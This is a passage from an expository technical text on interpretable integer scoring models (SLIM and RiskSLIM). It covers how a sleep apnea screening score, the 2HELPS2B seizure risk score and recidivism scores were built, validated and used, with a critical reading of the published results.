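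The physicians also wanted the highest possible true positive rate within the limit, so Ustun and Rudin multiplied each missed case of apnea by 444/445 and each false alarm by 1/445. One missed case then counts as much as 444 false alarms. These weights alone would let the solver accept almost any number of false alarms to detect one more case. Because the limit allows only 88, the solver detects as many cases as it can within that number, and reduces false alarms further only when it can do so without missing more cases.

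The size limit is a sum of indicator variables:

Σⱼαⱼ ≤ 5

The five-input limit cuts the number of possible models from about 10⁴⁶ to about 10¹⁴. It also leaves little need for C₀, the soft penalty on each input. Ustun and Rudin set C₀ so low, at about 3 in 100 million, that the total penalty for using all 33 inputs would be smaller than the penalty for one false alarm. SLIM would therefore never give up a correct prediction to use fewer than five inputs.

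The sign constraints narrowed the range of particular coefficients. Hypertension, for example, could have from 0 to 10 points instead of −10 to 10. The model could still leave hypertension out by giving it 0 points, but hypertension could not lower a patient's score.

The same indicator variables can express requests that these physicians did not make. One of Ustun and Rudin's examples is an if-then constraint:

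α(heart attack) + α(hypertension) ≤ 2·α(stroke)

If the model leaves out stroke, the right-hand side is 0 and the model must also leave out the other two. If it includes stroke, the right-hand side is 2 and the constraint has no effect. The constraint restricts which questions the model includes, regardless of whether a particular patient has had a stroke.

A soft preference between two inputs goes into the objective. If the physicians would rather rely on hypertension than on snoring, which patients may not notice in themselves, the modeller sets

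C₀(snoring) = C₀(hypertension) + δ

With the ordinary loss, δ = 0.02 corresponds to two percentage points of training accuracy. The apnea project gave missed cases a weight of almost 1, so the same δ would correspond to about 39 more detected cases, or 2.6 percentage points of true positive rate. A modeller who uses δ therefore has to explain it to physicians in the units of the objective being optimized.

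Ustun and Rudin suggest a similar adjustment for incomplete data. If *m* of the *N* patients left a question blank and the modeller filled in guesses, the penalty for that input rises by *m*/*N*. For a question that 96 of the 1,922 patients skipped, the increase is five percentage points of accuracy.

### The score and its competitors

The final model has five lines:

| Characteristic | Points |
|---|---|
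| Age 60 or over | 4 |
| Hypertension | 4 |
| Body mass index (BMI) 30 or over | 2 |
| BMI 40 or over | 2 more |
| Female | −6 |

The score predicts apnea if the total is above 1. BMI is weight in kilograms divided by the square of height in metres.

To estimate how well such a model works on new patients, Ustun and Rudin divided the patients into ten groups, trained on nine, tested on the tenth, and repeated this until every group had been the test group. They then trained the final model on all the patients. They limited the solver to one hour per model.

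They compared SLIM with eight standard methods. Lasso, ridge regression and Elastic Net are kinds of logistic regression that penalise large coefficients. Lasso sets some coefficients to zero, ridge regression shrinks coefficients without removing any, and Elastic Net combines the two penalties. A support vector machine (SVM) finds a boundary between two classes, either straight (linear) or curved. CART and C5.0 produce decision trees, and C5.0 can also produce lists of rules. In the table below, size means the number of coefficients, tree leaves or rules in the final model, or the number of inputs for the curved SVM.

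| Method | Size | TPR on test patients | FPR on test patients | Settings that met all three demands |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SLIM | 5 | 61.4% | 20.9% | 1 of 1 |
| Lasso | 3 | 29.3% | 8.6% | 4.8% of 39,000 |
| Elastic Net | 3 | 44.2% | 18.8% | 1.0% of 975,000 |
| Ridge regression | 30 | 66.0% | 20.6% | none of 39,000 |
| SVM, linear | 31 | 62.7% | 19.8% | none of 975 |
| SVM, curved | 33 | 64.3% | 20.8% | none of 975 |
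| C5.0 rules | 26 | 84.0% | 43.0% | none of 39 |
| C5.0 tree | 39 | 81.3% | 42.9% | none of 39 |
| CART | 8 | 93.0% | 70.4% | none of 39 |

The last column shows how much trial and error each method needs. SLIM needed one setting because the demands were part of the problem. The trees and rules never got below a false positive rate of 20%, and ridge regression and the SVMs never got down to five inputs. (The settings that the paper lists for Elastic Net multiply to 741,000, not 975,000, but the success rate is tiny on either count.)

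SLIM's false positive rate on test patients averaged 20.9%, slightly above the limit, and ranged from 15.0% to 30.4%. In training, the rate stayed within the limit in all ten runs, between 19.3% and 20.0%, but a constraint on training data cannot guarantee the rate on new patients. Much of the range on test patients is probably chance, because each test group had only about 44 people without apnea, and one more false alarm raises the rate by more than two points. Ustun and Rudin allowed the other methods the same 20.9%. A clinic that needs the limit to hold in practice would have to train with a stricter one, perhaps 17% or 18%.

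Limiting the score's size may help keep its false positive rate within the 20% limit on new patients. Two other versions were trained under the same 20% limit but could have up to ten inputs and a wider range of points. The version Ustun and colleagues report, with inputs selected from 17 candidates, had a false positive rate of 23.0% on test patients. The 2014 version, with inputs selected from 112, reached 25.1%. A program with more freedom can fit more of the chance patterns in the training data, including those that make the false positive rate look low. This evidence is only suggestive because the versions also differ in other ways.

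The physicians' demands reduced the number of detected cases only modestly. Ridge regression, with 30 inputs, detected 4.6 percentage points more of the apnea cases than SLIM, or about 68 of the 1,478 patients with apnea. Rudin and Ustun report that all the methods performed about equally well without the operational constraints, which is an example of the Rashomon effect. The methods differed only when the model had to be small.

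Lasso and Elastic Net met the demands, but their formulas led them to detect far fewer cases. The final Lasso model adds 0.13 for snoring and 0.12 for hypertension, subtracts 0.26 for being female and a constant 0.17, and predicts apnea if the total is above zero. Only a man who both snores and has hypertension scores above zero. A woman with both conditions scores −0.18, so the model never flags a woman. The Elastic Net model uses the same three inputs and never flags a woman either, although women made up about 35% of the apnea patients. According to Ustun and Rudin, the physicians found these models consistent with medical knowledge but rejected them because they detected too few cases. None of the three demands required a model to be able to detect apnea in women, which suggests that an audience can easily leave out a requirement it would insist on if somebody raised it.

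SLIM's lead over Lasso also depends on the size limit. Lasso and Elastic Net needed at least eight coefficients to detect as many cases as SLIM did with five. When models could use up to ten inputs, Ustun and colleagues found a nine-line Lasso model with a true positive rate of 63.7% and a false positive rate of 22.3%, compared with 64.2% and 23.0% for SLIM. The remaining difference was that the Lasso points were numbers like 0.81 and −0.96, which a user would have to round.

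The results also depend on the rules for choosing among settings. In the 2014 comparison, also with a limit of ten, Ustun and Rudin discarded any setting that broke a demand in even one of the ten runs, and the best remaining Lasso setting detected only 47.5% of cases. In the 2015 comparison they used a more lenient rule and looked at the final models when choosing, which they admit may have favoured SLIM's competitors. However, all eight competitors were general-purpose methods. A fairer test would include methods designed to produce scoring systems, such as careful rounding of a five-input logistic regression.

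### Records or symptoms

The hospital also wanted to know whether a score could use only information that a computer could in principle take from medical records, leaving out symptoms, which a clinic has to ask about. Ustun and colleagues tested this by training models on different sets of inputs and comparing their area under the curve (AUC), the probability that a randomly chosen patient with apnea scores higher than one without. The AUC was 0.785 with all the inputs, 0.775 with the 17 from medical history and 0.670 with the 14 about symptoms.

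Leaving out symptoms is a hard constraint, but here it made almost no difference. The five-line score that SLIM found with medical history alone is identical to the one it found with all 33 inputs, which included snoring. This match also bears on whether the score is the best of its size, for which neither paper reports a certificate of optimality. Training with medical history alone took less than ten minutes of the hour allowed, which suggests that the solver finished its search.

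### Three patients scored by hand

One argument for whole-number points is that people can learn how a model works by trying it on typical cases. The physicians made this point about the 2014 version, and with the five-line score they used the method to put the model into words. Their rule for a man is to predict apnea if he is 60 or over, has hypertension, or has a BMI of at least 30. For a woman, it is to predict apnea if she has a BMI of at least 40 and is also either 60 or over or hypertensive. Here are three invented patients:

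| Patient | Calculation | Total | Score | Verbal rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Man of 45, BMI 32, no hypertension | 2 | 2 | Apnea | Apnea |
| Woman of 50, BMI 36, hypertension | 4 + 2 − 6 | 0 | No apnea | No apnea |
| Woman of 64, BMI 27, hypertension | 4 + 4 − 6 | 2 | Apnea | No apnea |

The verbal rule is wrong about the woman of 64. Her 2 points put her above the threshold of 1, but the rule excludes her because her BMI is below 40. A woman needs 8 points to offset the −6 and pass the threshold. Age and hypertension each add 4, and a BMI of 40 adds 2 + 2, so any two of the three are enough. The published rule omits the combination of age and hypertension.

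The mistake appears both in the paper by Ustun and Rudin and in the medical article, which has two of the hospital's physicians among its authors. Neither the inventors of the method nor the physicians who had set the demands noticed it, although the model has only five lines. The mistake shows that a person can calculate every total correctly and still misdescribe what the model does, though a single case doesn't show how often doctors misread scores. In Lipton's terms, the model is simulatable, but the verbal rule is a post-hoc explanation, and such explanations can be unfaithful to the model. A doctor who relied on the remembered rule instead of the card would fail to refer some older women with high blood pressure.

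It is also misleading to read the points as a general ranking of risk factors, because what a line contributes depends on how close the other lines have brought the patient to the threshold. Hypertension has twice as many points as a BMI of 30, but for a man either is enough on its own, so the difference never matters. The extra 2 points for a BMI of 40 never change the prediction for a man, and a BMI between 30 and 39 never changes it for a woman.

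The size of the points depends partly on how SLIM counts errors. Every line has an even number of points, so halving them to 2, 2, 1, 1 and −3 and flagging anyone with at least 1 point would give exactly the same predictions. SLIM normally chooses the smaller of two equivalent sets of points, but it also counts a total sᵢ of exactly zero as an error, whether or not the patient has apnea. With a whole-number constant, the halved score would produce such totals.

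A simple table would solve all of these problems. The score distinguishes two age groups, three ranges of BMI, two sexes, and patients with and without hypertension, which makes 24 kinds of patient. A table with 24 rows would therefore describe the model completely, and anyone could check a verbal rule against it. This rule fails in two rows, for women of 60 or over with hypertension and a BMI either below 30 or from 30 to 39.

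The physicians' first demand, a limit on false positives, can determine whether a score flags the woman of 50. Ustun and colleagues also trained a five-line score with a false positive limit of 40%. It gives 2 points each for being 60 or over, hypertension, a BMI of at least 25 and a BMI of at least 40, and subtracts only 2 for being female. A positive total predicts apnea. She has 2 + 2 − 2 = 2 points, so this version flags her.

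### Use after publication

The final model's rates on the training data imply that it flags about 1,003 of the 1,922 patients, of whom 916 have apnea. Of the 919 it does not flag, 562 (61%) also have apnea, so a negative result cannot rule out the condition in a clinic like this one. Ustun and colleagues make the same point about their ten-line score. A negative result lowers a patient's probability of apnea only to 52% where 70% of people have it. The score is more useful for deciding whom to test where 10% have apnea, because a positive result raises the probability to 23% and a negative result lowers it to 5%.

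They also say they cannot determine whether their results hold in other settings. STOP-BANG gives reason for caution, because its false positive rate was about 44% in the original study of surgical patients but 52% and 86% in later studies of people referred for suspected apnea or to a sleep clinic.

Accounts of the score's later use give little detail. In the abstract of the 2016 journal version, Ustun and Rudin say that the laboratory project is using SLIM to create a score, but not that doctors use it. In their later account, they write that no automated apnea score is in place in the United States. They estimate that introducing theirs nationally would save $4.3 billion in a year through fewer car accidents, after $1.6 billion in costs. This rough projection assumes that the hospital's patients represent everyone at risk in the country. Their accuracy figures come from the original tests.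 *A Survey on Recent Advances in Machine Learning Based Sleep Apnea Detection* likewise repeats the published figures for the ten-line score without testing it on new patients.

*Efficient Screening in Obstructive Sleep Apnea Using Sequential Machine Learning Models* provides some independent support for the choice of inputs. Its model worked best with age, sex, BMI, snoring and hypertension, four of which are in the SLIM score. But that model used a different algorithm and distinguished apnea from insomnia, so its results do not validate the SLIM score's points or threshold.

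### Newer solvers

SLIM itself is still in use. The survey *Trustworthy Machine Learning through the Lens of Combinatorial Optimization* (2026) presents SLIM's integer program as the formulation for learning sparse scoring systems. *Model Multiplicity and Predictive Arbitrariness in Recidivism Risk Assessment* (2026) applies SLIM with sign constraints that match the expectations of prison staff.

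In the apnea project, the researchers had to fix cut-offs such as 60 years or a BMI of 30 before training, and the solver could only choose among them. The survey describes a 2024 method by Molero-Río and D'Ambrosio that chooses the cut-offs and the points together. *Buffered AUC maximization for scoring systems via mixed-integer optimization* (2026) limits the number of questions instead of the number of terms. The apnea score has five terms but only four questions, since two of the terms concern BMI. Counting questions is arguably better if the aim is to save the physician's time, although a reader still has to understand all five terms.

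SLIM is still slow on some problems. *Learning an Interpretable Risk Scoring System for Maximizing Decision Net Benefit* (2026) reports SLIM's running times on several standard datasets, with a limit of ten minutes. SLIM found a provably optimal model for breast cancer biopsies in 9 seconds and for poisonous mushrooms in less than one. On data about income, heart disease and spam e-mail, it ran out of time with gaps of 58% to 90% between the best model it had found and the solver's bound on the best possible. A model with a large gap may still be good, but the solver has not ruled out a much better one. The paper's own method, which maximizes a measure of clinical benefit instead of accuracy, solved the spam problem in 4 seconds but also failed to finish on the income data.

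Other methods avoid the exhaustive search. *Automatic Construction of Clinical Scoring Systems with LLM Agents* (2026) uses language models to build clinical scores and compares them with those from two other methods. FasterRisk is a quick method that improves a score by adjusting its coefficients in turn. RiskSLIM, which the paper allows up to 3,000 seconds, is a relative of SLIM that estimates probabilities. Both use a smooth loss instead of the error count, which makes them a poor fit for a demand like the apnea physicians' 20% limit. Rudin and Ustun note that SLIM can handle constraints on error rates, whereas RiskSLIM's constraints apply to the risk estimates.

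## A seizure risk score for intensive care, from its constraints to its use in hospitals

The apnea score gives a yes or no because a sleep clinic only has to decide whether to send a patient for the overnight test. Doctors in intensive care have several decisions to make about seizures. Patients with brain injuries often have seizures that damage the brain without any outward sign. According to UW School of Medicine and Public Health's *New clinical tool identifies patients likely to have seizures*, more than 75% of the time, doctors cannot detect critically ill patients' seizures by observation. Hospitals therefore use continuous electroencephalography (EEG), which records the brain's electrical activity through scalp electrodes for hours or days. Monitors are limited, so keeping one patient on EEG can mean that another goes without.

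Ustun and Rudin explain in *Learning Optimized Risk Scores* (2019) that neurologists use these recordings to decide whether a patient can leave intensive care, needs more monitoring or should have medication. Each decision depends on a different level of risk. A yes-or-no score has a single cut-off, which the modeller fixes in training, whereas a probability lets physicians choose a cut-off for each decision. But a wrong probability can harm patients. If a score gives 5% for patients whose real risk is 25%, the hospital will take them off monitoring too soon.

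### Training a score to give probabilities

RiskSLIM, short for Risk-calibrated Supersparse Linear Integer Model, is Ustun and Rudin's method for fitting scores of this kind. Like SLIM, it searches for a few small whole-number points. It then converts a patient's total sᵢ, which includes the constant λ₀, into a probability:

pᵢ = 1/(1 + exp(−sᵢ))

A total of 0 gives 50%, a total of −2 gives 11.9%, and a total of −3 gives 4.7%. Each additional point multiplies the odds by about 2.7. The training problem becomes

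minimize (1/*N*)·Σᵢ log(1 + exp(−yᵢsᵢ)) + C₀·Σⱼαⱼ, subject to λ ∈ *L*

The first term, the logistic loss, replaces SLIM's count of errors. The lower the probability the model gave to what happened, the larger the loss. The other symbols mean the same as in SLIM, except that C₀, the penalty for each input, is measured in units of logistic loss instead of percentage points of accuracy.

Suppose 100 patients have identical records and 12 of them have seizures. Predictions of 4.7%, 11.9% and 26.9% all produce 12 errors, because each is below 50% and so counts as "no seizure". Their logistic losses are 0.409, 0.367 and 0.433, respectively. The solver minimizes this loss, so it chooses 11.9%, the prediction closest to the true rate.

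A model is calibrated if its predicted risks match the rates at which the outcome occurs. Ustun and Rudin measure this with the expected calibration error,

CAL = (1/*N*)·Σₛ Nₛ·|pₛ − p̄ₛ|

where Nₛ is the number of patients with a total of *s*, pₛ is their predicted risk, and p̄ₛ is the share of them who had the outcome. A CAL of 3% means that the two differ by three percentage points for the average patient. The AUC cannot detect such errors because it depends only on the order in which a model ranks patients.

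People usually make risk scores by fitting a logistic regression and simplifying its coefficients. The simplification can make calibration much worse while barely affecting the AUC. Ustun and Rudin show this with census data on who earns more than $50,000 a year. A score that added or subtracted one point for each chosen input had an AUC of 0.814, compared with 0.854 for RiskSLIM, but its calibration error was 25.4%, compared with RiskSLIM's 2.6%.

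Whole-number points also limit which probabilities a score can give. If the inputs are yes-or-no questions, the possible risks are always 4.7%, 11.9%, 26.9%, 50%, 73.1% and so on. These percentages recur in Ustun and Rudin's scores for seizures, rearrest and poisonous mushrooms. The data determine which of these risks a patient is assigned but cannot change the available values, so a group with a true risk of 35% has to be placed at 26.9% or 50%.

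### Cutting planes in a small example

The logistic loss is a curve, but the most reliable solvers for whole-number problems work with straight lines. A cutting-plane method replaces the curve with lines that touch it from below, or with flat planes if there are several inputs. In the example of the 100 identical patients, the only unknown is now the total they all share, a whole number from −5 to 5.

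1. The solver draws a line that touches the curve at a total of 0. The line slopes downward to the left, so within the range it is lowest at −5.
2. The solver calculates the true loss at −5, which is 0.607, and draws a second line that touches the curve there.
3. It looks for the whole number at which the higher of the two lines is lowest. This is −2, where the higher line is at 0.267. The true loss at −2 is 0.367.

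The lines never rise above the curve, so no total can have a loss below 0.267, and the solver has found one with a loss of 0.367. Adding two more lines, which touch the curve at −2 and −1, raises the lower limit to 0.367 and proves that −2 is the best choice.

The optimality gap is the difference between the best loss found and the lower limit, divided by the best loss found. In the full problem, both figures include the penalty on inputs. The gap is 27% after the third step and zero at the end. A gap of zero is called a certificate of optimality, because it means the solver has proved that no model in the feasible set scores better on the training objective.

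With many inputs, the third step is a hard whole-number problem, and each added plane makes it harder. In a test with 20 inputs and 50,000 artificial cases, the standard method stalled in its 86th round, and the best score it had found after six hours was poor. Ustun and Rudin's version adds planes during a single branching search, so it doesn't have to finish solving a whole-number problem before adding the next plane. It came within 10% of the best possible value in nine minutes. The solver uses the training data only when it computes a new plane, so this part of the work grows in proportion to the number of cases.

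### Five kinds of requirement

A modeller can add any requirement that can be written in terms of the points and the indicator variables αⱼ. Ustun and Rudin give examples of five kinds:

| Requirement | Example |
|---|---|
| Number of inputs | Use between 5 and 10 inputs |
| Choice within a group | Include male or female, but not both |
| Thresholds | Use at most three cut-offs for age |
| Logical structure | If the model includes male, it must include hypertension or a BMI of at least 30 |
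| Side information | Predict a risk of at least 90% for men with hypertension |

For the thresholds, the modeller creates a yes-or-no input for every age from 1 to 100, such as "aged 45 or under", and requires

Σₖ α(age ≤ *k*) ≤ 3, with *k* from 1 to 100

The solver then chooses the cut-offs together with the points.

The side information takes slightly more work. A risk of 90% corresponds to a total of log(0.9/0.1), or about 2.2. Since totals are whole numbers, the constraint is

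λ₀ + λ(male) + λ(hypertension) ≥ 3

which makes the risk at least 95.3%. This covers men with hypertension who have none of the model's other characteristics. If other inputs can subtract points, the modeller has to increase the 3 by the most they could subtract. Side information is a stronger demand than a sign constraint because it fixes the size of a risk as well as the direction of an effect. If the experts are mistaken, it will also do more damage.

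### The six-item score

Ustun and Rudin worked on the seizure score with neurologists at Massachusetts General Hospital and the University of Wisconsin. They had 5,427 EEG recordings and 87 inputs describing patients' medical history and patterns in the recordings. By their count, 12.5% of patients had a seizure. The neurologists wanted calibrated risks, a model small enough for experts to check, and points that agreed with medical knowledge. Ustun and Rudin therefore allowed at most six inputs and added sign constraints for known risk factors.

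Struck, Ustun and colleagues (2017), in *Association of an Electroencephalography-Based Risk Score With Seizure Probability in Hospitalized Patients*, published the result under the name 2HELPS2B, which is a mnemonic for the whole model:

| Letters | Item | Points |
|---|---|---|
| 2H | A repeating pattern with a frequency above 2 hertz (cycles per second) | 1 |
| E | Epileptiform discharges (isolated spikes or sharp waves) | 1 |
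| L | Repeating discharges or slow waves on one side of the brain, or independent repeating discharges on both sides | 1 |
| P | "Plus" features, meaning extra fast, sharp or rhythmic activity on top of a pattern | 1 |
| S | A previous seizure | 1 |
| 2B | Brief rhythmic discharges, which last less than ten seconds | 2 |

A score of 0 means a seizure risk of about 5%, and each further point raises the risk, to 12%, 27%, 50%, 73%, 88% and over 95%.

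On recordings left out of training, 2HELPS2B had a CAL of 2.7% and an AUC of 0.819. Struck and colleagues also fitted a logistic regression under the same constraints. It ranked patients equally well, with an AUC of 0.821, but its CAL was 8.9%. RiskSLIM's advantage was therefore in the probabilities, which the neurologists had asked for. A logistic regression without the constraints did slightly better than 2HELPS2B on both measures, with a CAL of 2.0% and an AUC of 0.837, but it used 21 inputs, while a doctor can add up the 2HELPS2B score mentally.

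### A four-item version and its competitors

The neurologists then asked whether an even simpler score would do nearly as well, since two of the six items can require a doctor to check a recording for several different patterns. They limited the new score to four inputs, kept the sign constraints, and wrote about two dozen rules on how inputs could be combined. For example, the score could refer to specific EEG patterns or to "any pattern", but not both. It could use a pattern's frequency either as a number or as cut-offs, with at most two cut-offs per pattern.

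The RiskSLIM score gives 2 points for brief rhythmic discharges, 2 for repeating discharges on one side of the brain, 1 for a previous seizure and 1 for epileptiform discharges. Ustun and Rudin also state it as a verbal rule, in which a patient with either of the first two items, or both of the last two, scores at least 2, which corresponds to a risk of 27% or more. This rule matches the points exactly, unlike the published verbal rule for the apnea score.

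Ustun and Rudin compared this score with several methods for simplifying a logistic regression. The traditional methods fit one regression, then round its coefficients, rescale and round them, or replace each with a single point. The "pooled" methods fit regressions with 1,100 different settings, convert each into a score, discard the scores that break a rule, and keep the best one that remains.

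| Method | Inputs | CAL | AUC | Met every requirement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RiskSLIM | 4 | 2.5% | 0.801 | Yes |
| Pooled rounding, best version | 3 | 2.8% | 0.745 | Yes |
| Logistic regression with few inputs, not rounded | 4 | 4.4% | 0.742 | No |
| Rescaling and rounding | 4 | 12.4% | 0.761 | No |
| One point per input | 4 | 24.6% | 0.759 | No |
| Logistic regression without the requirements | 29 | 2.6% | 0.844 | No |

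Pooling takes a lot of work. At most 20% of the settings produced a score that met every requirement, and for some kinds of rounding only 2% did. Choosing the best score and estimating its performance fairly required fitting 33,000 models, compared with six for RiskSLIM.

### What a certificate says about the requirements

The neurologists' requirements lower the AUC by at most 0.043, since the RiskSLIM score meets them with an AUC of 0.801 and the unrestricted regression reaches 0.844. A hospital that had only the pooled methods, with their AUC of 0.745, would have estimated the loss at about 0.10. More than half of that apparent loss came from the pooled methods' poor search.

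Without a certificate, nobody could know whether 0.801 was also the result of a poor search. The solver reached a gap of zero within 20 minutes, which proves that no other score in the feasible set has a lower training objective. If a certified model performs badly, searching longer will not help, and Ustun and Rudin conclude that the constraints are too restrictive. Their conclusion holds as long as an unrestricted model does well on the same data, as it did here. If the unrestricted model also performs badly, the inputs may not predict the outcome, and relaxing the constraints would achieve little.

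Certificates also let modellers measure how much a requirement reduces performance, by solving the problem with and without it and comparing the two certified models. Allowing a fifth input in the seizure score raised the AUC from 0.801 to 0.816. The neurologists decided against adding this input, a frequency of 2 hertz or more in any pattern, because it would have taken doctors longer to check. The gain was also small compared with the variation between test groups, where the AUC of the four-input score ranged from 0.758 to 0.841.

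The fifth input made calibration on test patients slightly worse, raising CAL from 2.5% to 3.4%. This can happen because the certificate covers only the training objective and the training data. The measured effect of a requirement on AUC or CAL is therefore an estimate, even when both models are certified. The effect also depends on which other requirements apply. For instance, banning "any pattern" inputs might not affect the performance of a four-item score but might worsen that of a six-item score. Ustun and Rudin report a separate effect only for the size limit.

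If the solver runs out of time, the modeller knows only a range for how much a requirement raises the training loss. The certified four-item score has a loss of 0.293. Suppose that, without one of the requirements, the solver finds a score with a loss of 0.290 but can prove only that no score has a loss below 0.270. The requirement then raises the loss by between 0.003 and 0.023, which may be too wide a range to settle a disagreement about whether to keep it. An unfinished search can even return a worse model after the modeller removes a requirement. In Ustun and Rudin's tests on six public datasets, RiskSLIM finished in under 20 minutes each time, with little or no gap between the best loss it found and the proven lower bound. Closely related inputs and inputs with many possible values slowed it down.

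### Validation in other patients

Hospitals use the six-item 2HELPS2B, the version examined in the clinical studies. Struck, Tabaeizadeh Fesharaki and colleagues tested it on 2,111 new patients at six centres in the United States and Belgium (*Assessment of the Validity of the 2HELPS2B Score*, 2020). The AUC was 0.804 and the calibration error (CAL) was 4.0%.

| Score | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 or more |
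|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Predicted risk | under 5% | 12% | 27% | 50% | 73% | 88% |
| Seizures in the original patients | 3% | 12% | 34% | 52% | 71% | 84% |
| Seizures in the new patients | 4% | 15% | 34% | 55% | 75% | 93% |

This is good evidence that the score predicts well, especially as seizures were much more common among the new patients (22.3%). But several of the score's developers also ran the validation, and the confidence interval for the CAL extends to 6.2%, above the target of less than 5% that they had set.

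The table also shows that for a score of 2, the predicted risk was 27% but the observed rate was 34% in both groups. This error is hard to see in the CAL because the CAL is an average, and more than half of the original patients scored 0. The likely cause is that the score cannot assign a risk between 27% and 50%. A hospital could correct this without changing the points by printing the observed rate next to each score.

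Struck and colleagues then turned the score into advice on how long to monitor. They calculated the score from the first hour of EEG and excluded patients who had a seizure in that hour. For 1,253 patients with exact seizure times, they estimated how the remaining risk of a seizure within 72 hours fell as monitoring continued. To bring the risk of missing a seizure below 5%, they recommend one hour of EEG for a score of 0, 12 hours for a score of 1, and at least 24 hours for a score of 2 or more.

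In practice, the probabilities led to a rule with three categories, which is not far from the yes-or-no answers of SLIM. But hospitals can still change the cut-off. One that will accept only a 2% risk can use the same score with monitoring times of 3.3, 29 and 30.3 hours, whereas a SLIM score would have to be retrained for each level of risk.

Users may also disagree about what the percentages mean. Ustun and Rudin describe the outcome as a seizure in the next 24 hours. The 2017 article counts seizures during the recording, and its database did not include the recordings' lengths. QxMD's *2HELPS2B Score*, an online calculator for doctors, gives the same percentages for 72 hours. All three could be roughly right only if most seizures occur early. A doctor who adds up the points correctly may still not know what period "27%" covers.

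### Studies from 2025

Valaparla, Sharma and colleagues (2025), in *Optimization of continuous EEG monitoring in the inpatient setting*, studied what happened when three hospital campuses in Texas put the score into their EEG reports. From January 2025, a template in the electronic record added the score, the risk and the recommended monitoring time, and the team reminded specialists to use it. The comparison covers patients who scored 2 or less and had no seizures:

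| Score | Average hours before | Average hours after | Recommended hours |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 22.4 | 16.4 | 1 |
| 1 | 27.6 | 22 | 12 |
| 2 | 30.8 | 26 | 24 |

Valaparla and colleagues aimed for a 30% reduction and report 22.5%. That figure matches the fall from December, the month with the highest average, to February, the month with the lowest. The averages in the table imply an overall fall of about 15%, from 26.6 to 22.6 hours. The study had no comparison group and its "before" period lasted only two months, so other changes at the hospitals may have contributed.

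They also cite the absence of seizures among the 101 low-scoring patients in the later period as support for the score. It supports the ranking, because all 18 patients who had seizures scored above 2. But the predicted risks imply about 17 seizures among those 101 patients. Either the probabilities were much too high for these hospitals, where many patients were on general wards, or the monitoring missed some seizures. Specialists may also have assigned some scores after seeing a seizure, which would make the ranking look better than it was.

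Many hospitals cannot offer continuous EEG. Hsiao, Chang and colleagues (2025), in *Predicting Seizure Risk from Routine Electroencephalographs in Medical Intensive Care Units*, applied the score to 670 routine recordings in Taiwan, most of them 20 to 30 minutes long. Seizures followed 12% of the recordings with a score of 1 and all five with a score of 4 or more. The 12% matches the predicted risk, but this may be a coincidence, because Hsiao and colleagues counted clinical seizures, while the score's developers also counted seizures that appear only on the EEG. NeurologyLive (2024) reported that the score predicted about as well from one hour of recording with a rapid bedside device as it does from conventional EEG.

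Better decisions about monitoring may not save lives. *Adult Critical Care Electroencephalography Monitoring for Seizures*, a review, describes a Swiss trial that randomly assigned 364 patients to continuous EEG or to two 20-minute recordings. Continuous EEG detected more seizures, but six-month mortality was about the same in both groups. The more realistic benefit of 2HELPS2B is that hospitals can free up monitors and staff without missing many more seizures.

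### Whether simplicity explains its use

UNC School of Medicine's *Paper Alert* describes a 2025 study in North Carolina of whether 2HELPS2B can determine how long patients need monitoring. Struck and colleagues expected the score's simplicity to make it easy to fit into clinical work, and Valaparla and colleagues write that it made reports easier to interpret for staff with little EEG training. Neither group tested whether doctors adopted the score because it is simple, for example by giving some doctors the 21-input regression instead.

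There are other plausible explanations. The score came with a validation study, a memorable name and specific advice on how many hours to monitor patients, and neurologists at several large hospitals had helped to develop it. In Texas, it also came with a template and reminders. A computer could provide the same advice using a model with 21 inputs, and doctors who use an online calculator do not need the arithmetic to be easy.

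Simplicity may matter more at an earlier stage, when a specialist has to find each pattern in the recording before anyone can add up points. Every item left out of the score saves expert time, even if software does the sum. The treating doctor is a different audience and may see only a percentage and a number of hours. The Texas figures suggest that a simple score is not enough to change that doctor's practice. Patients with a score of 0 were still monitored for more than 16 hours on average, although the recommendation was one hour. Valaparla and colleagues found that most of the low-risk patients with more than 24 hours of EEG had suffered cardiac arrest, a group to which the score does not apply, and that doctors tended to continue monitoring heavily sedated patients.

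## Recidivism scores: one dataset, several kinds of decision

A judge and a defendant may want quite different things from a score that predicts recidivism (a return to crime after an earlier offence), whereas doctors and patients both benefit when a seizure score is right. Recidivism scores date from the 1920s, and judges, parole boards and social services use them for decisions in which mistakes have very different consequences. In *Interpretable Classification Models for Recidivism Prediction*, Zeng, Ustun and Rudin (2015) fitted over a thousand models to one set of prison records to find out whether readable scores could serve all these purposes.

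For three years, the US Department of Justice followed people who had been released from prison in 15 states in 1994. Zeng and colleagues used 33,796 of these records, after excluding unusual cases such as escapes and sentences of less than a year. They described each person with 48 yes-or-no inputs covering age, sex, earlier arrests, time served, misconduct in prison, and drug or alcohol abuse. They left out race and other socioeconomic factors because including them would have ruled out any use in sentencing. The records contained almost nothing about education, jobs or family.

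The researchers predicted six outcomes: an arrest within three years for any offence, for a drug offence, or for one of four kinds of violence. They compared nine methods, seven of which, including SLIM, Lasso and CART, were also in the apnea comparison. The other two, random forests and boosting, combine many decision trees into models too complicated for anyone to follow. SLIM models were limited to eight terms. The researchers trained each method on two thirds of the records and tested it on the rest.

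### Sentencing, parole and social services

Zeng and colleagues trained every method with 19 pairs of weights on missed arrests and false alarms. Giving missed arrests more weight makes a model flag more people, which raises both its true positive rate and its false positive rate. Plotting the two rates for a method's 19 models gives a ROC curve, and each kind of decision needs a different point on it.

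In sentencing, a false alarm can mean extra years in prison for someone who would not have offended again, so a low false positive rate matters most. A service that offers drug treatment or job training does little harm by including someone who would have managed without it, so it can accept many false alarms to reach most of the people at risk, if its budget allows. A parole board has to decide how to weigh the harm of keeping a harmless person in prison against the harm of releasing a dangerous one, which it cannot learn from any dataset.

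Zeng and colleagues contradict themselves about sentencing. When they explain their method, they write that sentencing needs a low FPR and screening a high TPR. When they present their final scores, most of which they chose under an FPR limit of 50%, they say that the scores may suit screening but that sentencing would need a "much higher TPR". Raising the TPR on the same ROC curve also raises the FPR, which they first said should be low for sentencing. The first statement makes more sense, and the second is probably a slip.

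The SLIM score for any arrest has a true positive rate of 76.6% and a false positive rate of 44.5%. Out of 1,000 prisoners like those in the dataset, about 590 will be arrested again, and the score flags 452 of them. It also flags 182 of the 410 who will not be. That many false positives could be acceptable in a treatment programme, but a judge who gave longer sentences to everyone flagged would be wrong about nearly three in ten of them.

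### Three models for any arrest

To compare how readable the methods' models are, Zeng and colleagues looked at small models with an FPR below 50%. SLIM and Lasso both produced scores with five lines:

| Characteristic | SLIM points | Lasso points |
|---|---|---|
| Five or more prior arrests | 2 | 0.63 |
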